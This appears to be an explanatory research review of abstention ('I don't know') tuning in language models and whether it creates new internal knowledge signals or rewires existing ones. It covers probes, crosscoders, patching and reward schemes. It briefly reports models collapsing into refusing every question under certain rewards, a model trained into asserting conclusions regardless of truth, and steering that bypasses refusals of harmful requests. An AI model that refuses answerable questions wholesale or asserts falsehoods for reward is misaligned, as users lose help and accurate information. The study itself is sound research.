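# Does abstention training create new knowledge-awareness features? Crosscoders, probe transfer and patching between checkpoints

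## Background: abstention training and the inside of a language model

Abstention tuning is further training that teaches a language model to decline questions it would probably answer wrongly. In pretraining, the long first phase, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This favours plausible continuations whether or not the model has learned the relevant facts, which is why abstention tuning is needed.

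*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used a nonexistent basketball player, Wilson Brown, as a test case. If asked where Brown was born, a model that has only been pretrained will typically name a city. After successful abstention tuning, it will answer that it does not know.

In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), researchers at Naver Cloud, Seoul National University and KAIST fine-tuned Llama 3.2-3B, a small pretrained model from Meta, in two ways. They then asked each version where the host of *Pressure Pad* was born. The version with ordinary fine-tuning answered "Glasgow, Scotland" and stopped. The version with abstention tuning gave the same city, then added a special token meaning "I don't know".

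Training may have built a new internal signal that separates questions the model can answer from questions it cannot, or it may have made an existing signal influence the answer for the first time. Both accounts predict the same reply about Wilson Brown, so telling them apart requires comparing the model saved before the training under study (the base checkpoint) with the model saved after it (the tuned checkpoint).

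### Inside the model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at a token position, together with those at earlier positions, and adds its own result:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell,\ \text{earlier positions})$$

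The running total $x$ is called the residual stream, and layers pass information to later layers through it. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. Training changes the weights, which are the numbers inside each $f_\ell$ that stay the same for every input. The values of $x$ on a particular input are called activations, and they can differ between two checkpoints given the same question.

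Ferrando and colleagues traced how a fact moves through Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Early attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between positions) merge a name into its last token. Later heads extract attributes of that name and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. This is one reason researchers studying knowledge in models often take measurements at the last token of a name or question.

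Many researchers hypothesize that a property of the input, such as sentiment or truthfulness, corresponds to a direction in activation space. If so, and $d$ is a unit vector in that direction, the dot product $x \cdot d$ measures how much of the property is present in an activation $x$. Replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha d$, which is called steering, should increase that amount. The chat version of Gemma 2 declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when Ferrando and colleagues steered it along a direction associated with familiar names.

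A linear probe finds a direction by supervised learning. The researcher records activations on many questions, marks each question as one the model can or cannot answer, and fits a vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

approximates the probability of "answerable", where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The points where $w \cdot x + b = 0$ form a flat boundary, and $(w \cdot x + b)/\lVert w \rVert$ is the signed distance from it. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, treat that distance as a measure of the model's confidence. They take it either at the last token of the question, before the model has generated anything, or at the end of the question and answer together.

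AUC is a common score for a probe. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) defines it for answers as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

A probe can only find a property that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

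$$a(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others alone. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a(x) \rVert_0,$$

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of entries in use. Each dictionary entry is a latent, with an activation $a_j(x)$ that varies by input and a fixed direction $d_j$, and ideally it matches one concept. Ferrando and colleagues found their familiar-name direction by searching for latents that were active on names the model could recall facts about and silent on other names. A crosscoder applies the same idea to two checkpoints at once.

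Abstention training might change a model's knowledge-awareness signal, its readout, or both. A knowledge-awareness signal is internal information that distinguishes what the model can answer from what it cannot. The readout is the computation that turns internal information into an answer or an abstention. A high AUC is evidence of a signal, but it doesn't show whether the readout uses that signal.

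### How abstention tuning works

The supervised recipes first test what the base checkpoint already gets right. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a pretrained model answer every question in a training set and compared its answers with the reference answers. They put the questions with matching answers in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set. In their main version, each training text contains the question, the reference answer, and a query about whether the model is sure, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A second version replaces the answer to an uncertain question with an expression of uncertainty. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to make the answer and the statement of certainty more probable.

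The choice between these versions matters when studying the model's internals later. The first version trains the model on correct answers to questions it had got wrong, so it may teach new facts as well as abstention, and either could cause a difference between the checkpoints. The second version does not have this problem.

An and colleagues follow the second pattern, with "I don't know" as the target for every unknown question, but they distrust labels based on accuracy alone, because a model can guess correctly by luck or be marked wrong because of formatting on a question it can answer. When they fitted a probe to separate known from unknown questions, the two sets overlapped heavily near the boundary, so they kept only the 25% of questions farthest from it and labelled each by the side it fell on. With Llama3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, their method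 scored 77.1 out of 100 on a combined measure of answering known questions and declining unknown ones, a modest gain over R-Tuning's 74.4.

The known/unknown split is a simplification. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* sampled five answers to each question and had a second model judge them. On HaluEval, a question-answering set, Llama 3.2-3B got none of the five right for about 48% of questions, all five right for about 12%, and some right for the remaining 40%. The grading method also affects how many questions count as unknown. On the science questions of SciQ, 40% scored zero under exact text matching and 14% under the judging model. The researchers attached the "I don't know" token only to questions with a score of zero, and they gave each question a training weight that rises with its score, from one sixth to one.

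Reinforcement learning needs no target texts. In GRPO, the algorithm behind several of these studies, the model samples a group of responses to a question, a program grades each one, and the update makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. For abstention, the grader gives separate rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". Their relative size determines when abstaining pays. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $r_{\text{abs}}$. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ from answering, so answering pays when

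$$p > \frac{1 + r_{\text{abs}}}{2}.$$

Terven and colleagues choose their rewards so that the break-even point equals a confidence threshold $\tau$ stated in the prompt: $1-\tau$ for a correct answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. They add that such a rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model can estimate its own $p$. The changes to reinforcement learning that they tested on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, produced no consistent gain.

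Fixed rewards can also lead a model to abstain on everything. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found that most of the sampled groups that affect how abstention develops held only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, an abstention scores above the average whenever it gets a higher reward than an error. The model therefore shifts towards abstention before it has had much chance to produce correct answers, and once every response in a group is an abstention, all rewards are equal and learning stops. To prevent this, *KARL* gives abstention a reward of 1 only when no response in the group is correct, and −1 otherwise. Its known/unknown label therefore changes with the model during training, whereas the supervised recipes fix the label beforehand.

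### Changing the reward for "I don't know"

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the abstention reward and held the other two rewards at 1 and −1. They trained two small chat models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, on MedMCQA. This dataset contains four-option questions from medical entrance exams, to which they added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The rates below are percentages of test questions. The break-even chance comes from the formula above, and the last column is correct answers divided by all answers given.

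| Model | Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even chance | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | before training | – | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 | 48 |
| Granite | −0.5 | 25 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 49 |
| Granite | −0.25 | 37.5 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 50 |
| Granite | 0 | 50 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 71 |
| Granite | 0.3 | 65 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | – |
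| Qwen | before training | – | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 | 71 |
| Qwen | −0.5 | 25 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 | 61 |
| Qwen | −0.25 | 37.5 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 | 64 |
| Qwen | 0 | 50 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 | 67 |
| Qwen | 0.3 | 65 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 | 82 |

The incentive explains much of this. At −0.5 the break-even chance is 25%, which is what blind guessing among four options achieves, so abstaining is never better than answering on average, and neither model abstained. At 0.3 the break-even chance is 65%. Granite, which had been right on about 45% of questions, abstained on all of them. Qwen abstained on 41%. Its wrong answers fell from 27.3% to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 65.4% to 48.0%.

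Models that abstained more did not always get better at choosing when to abstain. At a reward of zero, Qwen's abstention rate more than doubled, but its remaining answers were no more accurate than before training. Only Qwen's run at 0.3 and Granite's at 0 clearly show the model abstaining on questions it was more likely to get wrong. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, and the Granite figure of 71% is based on roughly twenty answers.

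Jha and colleagues also tried supervised training before the reinforcement learning. In one version they replaced the answers to a random 30% of training questions with "I don't know", so the labels did not depend on what the model could answer. With a reward of −0.25, Granite then abstained on 21% of questions, three times as often as with reinforcement learning alone, and was right on 49% of those it answered, about the same as before training. On a set of open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never abstained before training and never did after reinforcement learning alone, because the algorithm can only strengthen responses that appear in the samples.

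These rates don't show what changed inside the models. Qwen's run at 0.3 is equally consistent with a new knowledge-awareness signal and with an old signal newly connected to the answer. The random-label run may have involved neither, and may only have made the model generally more likely to choose the fifth option.

Other experiments improve a system's abstention without changing the model that produces the answers. Terven and colleagues froze their answering model's weights and trained a separate scorer to decide which of its answers to release. On TriviaQA, the system answered 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for a filter based on the original model's own confidence, and the error rate among those answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

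Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found the opposite combination in training that damages honesty and involves no abstention. On a logic task, they rewarded a small model for asserting that a conclusion followed from given facts, whether or not it did. In some runs, the model collapsed into making that assertion nearly every time. A linear probe they had fitted before the reinforcement learning could still detect from the collapsed model's activations whether the conclusion followed.

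### Which model is the "base"?

A comparison of checkpoints depends on where it starts, and papers use "base" for different starting points. For Zhang and colleagues it means a pretrained LLaMA or OpenLLaMA model, and in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* it means the pretrained Llama 3.2-3B. An and colleagues' "base LLM" is Llama3-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B. Jha and colleagues' base models are also chat models, which have already been trained extensively to follow instructions and hold conversations. Bottman and Oblomkov define the base as whatever model the reinforcement learning starts from.

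The difference matters because developers often include abstention tuning in chat training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's procedure. Engineers took snippets of pretraining data, had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one, and sampled several responses to each question. Llama 3 then graded the responses for informativeness and for correctness against the snippet. When the responses to a question were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 generated a refusal. The engineers used this data to train the chat model to decline questions it was unsure about. Ferrando and colleagues point out that Google also included refusals in Gemma 2's chat training to reduce invented answers.

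A chat model may already abstain before a study begins. Gao and colleagues tested chat models with a prompt that allowed abstention, without training them further. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 32.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 6.0%. If a probe finds a strong knowledge-awareness signal in that Llama model before a new round of abstention tuning, the new round cannot have created it. The signal may have come from pretraining or from Meta's own abstention tuning, and the experiment cannot determine which.

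Some studies examine the reverse case, in which the earlier checkpoint abstains well and the later one does worse. *Don't Make It Up* treats expressing ignorance as something that alignment training instils and later fine-tuning can damage. A signal that survives this damage is evidence about forgetting, but only indirect evidence about how abstention tuning works.

Starting from a pretrained checkpoint removes most of this ambiguity, but *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that pretrained models already refuse some harmful requests. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the direction that controls refusal in the chat version can also be used to induce or bypass refusal in the pretrained version. The transfer is weaker in LLaMA 1 7B. These experiments cover only refusals of harmful requests, and admitting ignorance may develop differently.

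## What counts as a new feature and what counts as a changed readout

A simplified model of the decision to abstain helps to keep apart the changes that abstention tuning might make. Let $h$ be the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position, such as the last token of a question. Let $w$ be the direction of the knowledge-awareness signal, so that $w \cdot h$ tends to be higher when the model doesn't know the answer. The later layers turn $h$ into an abstention score,

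$$s = u \cdot h + b,$$

and the model abstains when $s$ is above zero. The vector $u$ sets how much each direction in $h$ counts towards abstaining, and $b$ sets how readily the model abstains overall. Together they form the readout. Real layers are not linear, so this is only an approximation.

Some existing chat models behave roughly this way. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other chat models four-option questions and recorded each model's confidence in its choice. They then repeated the questions with an extra option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the other factors they tested. From the fitted curve, they estimated each model's implicit threshold, the confidence at which it abstained half the time. Gemma abstained less when they steered it towards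 higher confidence and more when they steered it towards lower confidence. They did no training, so the experiment doesn't show when the confidence signal or the threshold arose.

### Five possible changes

The simplest change is a shifted threshold, where training changes only $b$. Every question's score moves by the same amount, so the ranking of questions stays the same. The model abstains more on known and unknown questions alike.

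A threshold shift can also appear in the activations. If training adds the same vector $v$ to $h$ on every question, the score becomes

$$u \cdot (h + v) + b = u \cdot h + (b + u \cdot v),$$

which has the same effect on the answer as a change in $b$. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, produced something like this in Qwen3-4B, a chat model, without training it. They took the model's average activation on 64 questions about fictional things, such as who wrote an invented novel, and subtracted the average for 64 matching questions about real ones. Adding the resulting vector in some middle layers made the model abstain more on fictional questions, but also on answerable ones.

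Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studies LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. None of the tasks involved abstention tuning. On most of them, the vectors that the add-on contributed at 40 token positions almost all lay along a single line, even though half of those positions came from a passage unrelated to the training data. If the amount added is the same for every question, this is a threshold shift. If it is larger for unknown questions, it also helps the model distinguish them from known ones.

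When the signal gets stronger, $h$ changes but the direction $w$ stays the same. The gap between the average $w \cdot h$ on unknown questions and the average on known questions grows relative to the scatter within each group.

With a changed readout, $h$ stays the same and $u$ turns towards $w$, so information the model already had affects the output more. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) contains a mathematical model of an extreme case, in which the internal features never change and training adjusts only a linear readout. In this case, the first training step changes the output scores in proportion to how far the new data changed the target probabilities, so behaviour can shift at once. The fixed features are an assumption of the mathematical model, which concerns fine-tuning on synthetic text.

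If the signal has rotated, the tuned checkpoint carries the same information along a different direction $w'$. A probe fitted to $w$ then does worse, but a newly trained probe does as well as before.

The last possibility is that a linear probe can find the information in the tuned checkpoint, but none could find it in the base checkpoint. This comes closest to what people usually mean by a new feature. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that this can happen in small networks. Fine-tuning adds a neuron for a feature absent from pretraining, leaves the existing neurons intact, and needs a number of examples that grows only linearly with the dimension $d$. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in large language models.

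Some experiments suggest that large changes in behaviour don't require new features. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics problems adjusted only constant vectors added to the activations, and the gains were similar to those of full fine-tuning for nearly all combinations of model and dataset. The paper's interpretation relies on the working assumption that such a vector can amplify existing features but cannot create new ones. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a constant vector added before a nonlinear layer can activate units that were previously inactive.

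### Decodability, geometry, firing and causal use

A feature can be new in any of four ways: whether a probe can recover its information (decodability), which direction carries that information (geometry), which inputs activate the feature, and whether it has a causal effect on the answer. Training can change one of these without changing the others.

What can be decoded from a model's activations depends on the probe. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that transformer language models almost never map two different inputs to the same internal state, and gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from hidden activations. If the prompt and the way answers are generated are fixed, the question's text determines whether a given model will answer correctly. A powerful enough decoder could therefore recover "known" or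 "unknown" from the base checkpoint's activations even if that checkpoint had never computed the distinction.

Processing can never increase the mutual information between an input and a property, so tuning cannot add information about the property in this strict sense, but it can make that information easier to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what a limited observer can use, and show that computation can create information of this kind. Anyone who claims that a signal was "not decodable before" therefore needs to specify the probe type, layer, token position and amount of training data.

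Fine-tuning can also change SAE latent activations much more than it changes the raw activation vectors. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares activations before and after fine-tuning on four tasks, including mathematics and tool use but not abstention. The raw vectors kept a cosine similarity above 0.96, but when the same vectors went through a fixed SAE, the similarity of the latent activations fell as low as 0.557. The SAE's directions did not change, so the difference lay in which latents fired and how strongly. One likely reason is that a latent is zero below its threshold, so a small change in $h$ can switch it on or off.

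Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects and reports mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the prediction. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another image had no effect on the prediction. The same replacement flipped predictions in the middle layers, even though probes recovered little about the count from those layers.

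Another test, amnesic probing, removes the information that a probe uses and measures how the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that earlier work with this method found a probe's accuracy need not track how much the model relies on the information. The test has to remove all the target information and little else, or its result is hard to interpret.

### What abstention rates can show

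Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, describes a decision as a comparison between noisy evidence and a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to language models deciding whether to act. Let $H$ be the share of unknown questions on which a model abstains and $F$ the share of known questions on which it abstains. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, then

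$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well the model's abstentions separate the two groups. The criterion $c$ measures its overall reluctance to abstain.

Suppose a base checkpoint abstains on 20% of unknown questions and 5% of known ones. Since $z(0.20) = -0.84$ and $z(0.05) = -1.64$, the difference $d'$ is about 0.80. After abstention tuning, the model abstains on 60% of unknown questions, and $z(0.60) = 0.25$. If only the threshold moved, $d'$ is still 0.80, so $z(F) = 0.25 - 0.80 = -0.55$ and the model should abstain on about 29% of known questions. If it abstains on only 10% of them, $d'$ has risen to about 1.53.

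| | Abstains on unknown | Abstains on known | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 20% | 5% | 0.80 | 1.24 |
| After a pure threshold shift | 60% | 29% | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| After better discrimination | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

In the last row, the model has become better at choosing when to abstain and also more willing to do so.

This calculation depends on the sample size and, even more, on the assumption that scores for known and unknown questions have equal spread. With 100 questions of each kind, the rise from 0.80 to 1.53 is only a little over two standard errors. If the scores of unknown questions had a third of the spread of known ones, a threshold shift alone would produce exactly the rates of 60% and 10%. Researchers can avoid the equal-spread assumption by comparing graded scores, such as the log-odds of abstaining, instead of yes-or-no decisions. The AUC of graded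 scores doesn't depend on the threshold.

Comparisons of real models show both patterns. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks where they should either act or hold back. Between two DeepSeek releases, $d'$ barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while $c$ rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model abstained on roughly 46% of the tasks where it should have, down from 56%, and on 8% of the others, down from 13%. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, $d'$ rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and the model also became more inclined to act. Successive releases differ in many ways, so we cannot attribute these changes to abstention tuning.

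Dong and colleagues directly varied how models were trained to decide whether to use a tool. They steered models towards acting more or less readily, then trained each one to imitate its own steered version. In four models, this moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. Training on correct labels raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion. Supervised abstention tuning also uses labels that depend on what the model can answer, so one would expect it to change both.

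A higher $d'$ still doesn't show whether the signal or the readout improved. Suppose known and unknown questions differ by a distance $\delta$ along $w$, and the activations scatter around each average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and $w$, the sensitivity of the answers is

$$d' = \delta \cos\theta.$$

Let $\delta = 2$ and $\theta = 66°$ in the base checkpoint, which gives 0.80. Training can raise this to 1.53 either by turning the readout to $\theta = 40°$ with the signal unchanged or by increasing $\delta$ to 3.8 with the angle unchanged. With the threshold set accordingly, both lead to abstention on 60% of unknown and 10% of known questions, so no analysis of those rates can distinguish the two changes.

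The same ambiguity appears in research on face perception. *Adaptation aftereffects reveal how categorization training changes the encoding of face identity* attributes improved discrimination to a change in the neural channels that encode faces, but acknowledges that unchanged channels with a rescaled readout would lead to exactly the same predictions. Its argument for changed encoding rests on other evidence, such as the finding that the improvement transfers to unrelated tasks.

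### What each change predicts for the three methods

A researcher with access to the activations can distinguish the two explanations. In the example above, the best linear probe on the base checkpoint has an AUC of 0.92. After abstention training, the best linear probe still has an AUC of 0.92 if only the readout's direction changed, but above 0.99 if the signal grew.

A crosscoder looks for differences in the dictionary. In the form that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe, it reconstructs both checkpoints' activations from one set of latent activations $f_j(x)$ and two sets of directions:

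$$\hat{h}_{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + \beta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}_{\text{tuned}} = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} + \beta_{\text{tuned}}.$$

The vectors $\beta$ are constant offsets. A latent is tuned-only if $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has a norm near zero.

Cross-model patching combines one checkpoint's activations with the other's later layers. Placing tuned activations in the base checkpoint gives the score $u_{\text{base}} \cdot h_{\text{tuned}} + b_{\text{base}}$, and the reverse swap gives $u_{\text{tuned}} \cdot h_{\text{base}} + b_{\text{tuned}}$. The table shows the ideal results for a single-layer patch that replaces everything the later layers use.

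| Change | Crosscoder | Frozen probe (AUC) | Refit probe (AUC) | Tuned activations in base checkpoint | Base activations in tuned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold shifted in later layers | No new latent | Same | Same | Base behaviour | Tuned behaviour |
| Threshold shifted by a vector added earlier | Changed offset, or a tuned-only latent unrelated to knowledge | Same | Same | More abstention on all questions | Extra abstention disappears |
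| Stronger signal | Shared latent with a longer tuned direction | Rises | Rises | Better discrimination, if the base readout uses $w$ | Improvement disappears |
| Changed readout | No new latent | Same | Same | Base behaviour | Tuned behaviour |
| Rotated signal, with a readout that follows it | Shared latent with two different directions, or one latent for each checkpoint | Falls | Same | Worse discrimination | Worse discrimination |
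| Newly decodable information | Tuned-only latent | Near chance | Rises from chance | Little effect, unless the base readout happens to use the new direction | Improvement disappears |

Only the model's answers distinguish a threshold shift in the later layers from a changed readout. A threshold shift leaves $d'$, which measures how well abstention separates unknown questions from known ones, the same, while a changed readout alters it. A study therefore needs abstention rates on both known and unknown questions, even with full access to the activations.

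The entries for the frozen probe apply to AUC, not accuracy. If training adds a vector with a component along $w$, the probe's score rises on every question. The questions keep their ranking, so AUC doesn't change, but the old cut-off now classifies many known questions as unknown. A fall in the frozen probe's AUC is also harder to interpret when the refit probe's AUC falls too, because the gap between the two doesn't measure rotation and information loss separately, as Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) point out in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*.

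### Hard cases

We can classify some changes under these definitions only after further measurement. For example, a probe may decode a signal from the base checkpoint even though the model never abstains. A counterexample from Ravulapalli and Chadha, adapted to abstention, shows how this can happen. Suppose the output score for answering is always 0, and the score for abstaining is −2 on known questions and −1 on unknown ones. The model answers every question, yet its abstention score separates the two groups perfectly. Raising that score by 1.5 on every question makes the model abstain on exactly the unknown ones.

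What looks like a new ability is then only a threshold shift. In other models the scores may not depend on the signal, in which case moving the threshold would not help. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found this for the truth of negated statements in several pretrained models. Measuring the log-odds of abstaining in the base checkpoint shows which case applies. Training does not create a new signal in either case at the layer where the probe found it.

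Suppose the base checkpoint has a direction for unfamiliar names that fires only on people, and after abstention tuning it also fires on unfamiliar drugs. The direction is the same, and its effect on the answer may be too, but it now responds to more inputs. A standard crosscoder has no simple way to represent this because both checkpoints share its latent activations, so a latent that fires on drug names contributes to both reconstructions unless its base direction is zero. The crosscoder may therefore learn a tuned-only latent that points almost the same way as the existing shared one. A researcher would have to train a probe on the base checkpoint's activations for drug questions to find out whether it already distinguished familiar from unfamiliar drugs along some other direction. If it did, abstention tuning connected that distinction to the direction for unfamiliar names.

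Combinations of old features are difficult for another reason. Let $p = 1$ when a name is unfamiliar and $q = 1$ when the user asks for a fact and not for a story, and let both be 0 otherwise. A model should abstain only when both are 1. If the base checkpoint represents $p$ and $q$ along separate directions, the rule

$$p + q - 1.5 > 0$$

picks out exactly those cases. A linear probe can thus decode the combination even if the base checkpoint never computed it for itself, and the probe's success doesn't show that the combination existed as a feature.

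Some targets are true when exactly one of two conditions holds. For example, "Bokaro is not in China" is true because the city and country don't match and the sentence contains a negation. Across affirmative and negated sentences, a statement is true when there is either a match or a negation, but not both. No linear probe can recover this from the two conditions alone. If a linear probe can recover it after training, the information is newly decodable even though the model already represented both conditions.

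Copying a signal to another token position can also make it look new. Suppose the base checkpoint distinguishes known from unknown names at the last token of the name, but this signal never reaches the end of the prompt. If abstention tuning makes an attention head copy it there, probe accuracy rises from chance to high at the end of the prompt but doesn't change at the name. Patching the tuned checkpoint's activations into the base checkpoint at the name has no effect, because the base checkpoint still doesn't copy the signal to the end of the prompt. Patching them in at the end of the prompt may produce abstention. A study that measures only the final token would report a new signal, even though training only changed where an existing signal is copied.

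### Why the choice is not always clean

Whether a change counts as a new signal or a changed readout depends on the layer where we measure. Suppose training changes only the weights of layer 10. On the same input, the activations entering that layer are identical in the two checkpoints, so if we compare them there, the signal is unchanged and the readout has changed. If we compare them just after layer 10, the activations differ and the readout is the same. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim about the signal has to specify a layer as well as a token position.

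There is also more than one way to describe the same computation. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$u \cdot h = (M^{-\top} u) \cdot (M h).$$

If training rotates or stretches the activations and adjusts the readout to compensate, a frozen probe may fail even though every answer stays the same.

Neuroscientists debate a similar question about how practice improves vision. *Asymmetric stimulus representations bias visual perceptual learning* describes two hypotheses. In retuning, sensory neurons change their responses. In reweighting, later stages change how much weight they give to each neuron. *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback* presents evidence that the two may be intertwined. Learning raised firing rates in V4, a visual area of the brain, and the paper attributes this to feedback from the higher areas that use V4's output. A language model has no such feedback within a single forward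 pass, but during training the gradient that reaches an early layer depends on the weights of the layers above it, so the existing readout influences how the signal develops.

Abstention tuning may well change both the signal and its readout, and the improvement then doesn't divide neatly between them. In the formula $d' = \delta \cos\theta$, suppose training increases the signal $\delta$ from 2 to 2.6 and the readout term $\cos\theta$ from 0.40 to 0.59. Sensitivity rises from 0.80 to 1.53, a gain of 0.73. The stronger signal alone would have added 0.24 and the better readout alone 0.38. The remaining 0.11 comes from the combination of the two changes.

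## Knowledge signals that exist before chat training

The idea that abstention reuses existing features comes largely from work on Gemma 2. Ferrando and colleagues found SAE latents in the pretrained model that separate names the model can recall facts about from names it cannot. Steering the chat version along the same directions changed how often it declined to answer. They suggest that chat training repurposed a mechanism the pretrained model already had.

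Gemma 2's chat training was only partly abstention tuning. It included refusals meant to reduce invented answers, but it also taught the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so a difference between the base and chat checkpoints may be unrelated to admitting ignorance.

### Latents for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database, along with attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They had Gemma 2 predict the attributes and compared its answers with the database. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

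They then applied SAEs trained on the pretrained model to the activations at the last token of each name. Let $f^{\text{known}}$ be the share of known names on which a latent is active, and $f^{\text{unknown}}$ the share of unknown names. The separation score for detecting unknown names is

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}},$$

which equals 1 if the latent fires on every unknown name and no known one. For detecting known names, the subtraction goes the other way.

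A latent could score well overall by responding only to obscure basketball players. To find more general latents, the researchers chose the latent whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest. They excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off, and the most general latents were in the middle layers. The best unknown-name latent fires on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

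Familiar names are also easier to predict from the preceding text, so the latents might only track how predictable each token is. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on web text in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation between a latent's activation and the probability of the current token never exceeded 0.07.

Another test used 283 song titles released after the models' knowledge cutoff. The unknown-name latent fired on 53% of them in Gemma 2 2B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the known-name latent fired on 6% and 13%. This is good evidence that the signal exists before chat training, although the unknown-name latent missed nearly half the titles in Gemma 2 2B.

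### Steering and removing the direction

To test the effect on abstention, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. They added the unknown-name direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn. This made the model refuse almost every question for all four types of name. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly.

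The added vector had about twice the norm of the residual stream. If the vector is roughly perpendicular to the original activation, the original contributes only about a fifth of the sum's squared norm, since $1/(1 + 2^2) = 1/5$. Steering at this strength shows that the direction can cause refusals, but the chat model may never produce such an activation on its own.

One example suggests that a smaller steering coefficient can be enough to make the model refuse. Without steering, the model gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it did not know. With a coefficient of 200, roughly the norm of the activation, it replied that it had no access to real-time information. At 500, within the range used in the main experiment, it neither refused nor answered, and only described Barnhorst as a soccer player. At 1,200, its output began with a stray fragment of a word.

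Removing the direction is better evidence that the model normally uses it. The researchers edited every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

$$W \leftarrow W - W d^{\top} d,$$

where $d$ is the unknown-name direction as a unit row vector. After this edit, no part of the model can write anything along $d$. Refusals about unknown names fell sharply, so the unedited model's refusals depended on something carried along that direction.

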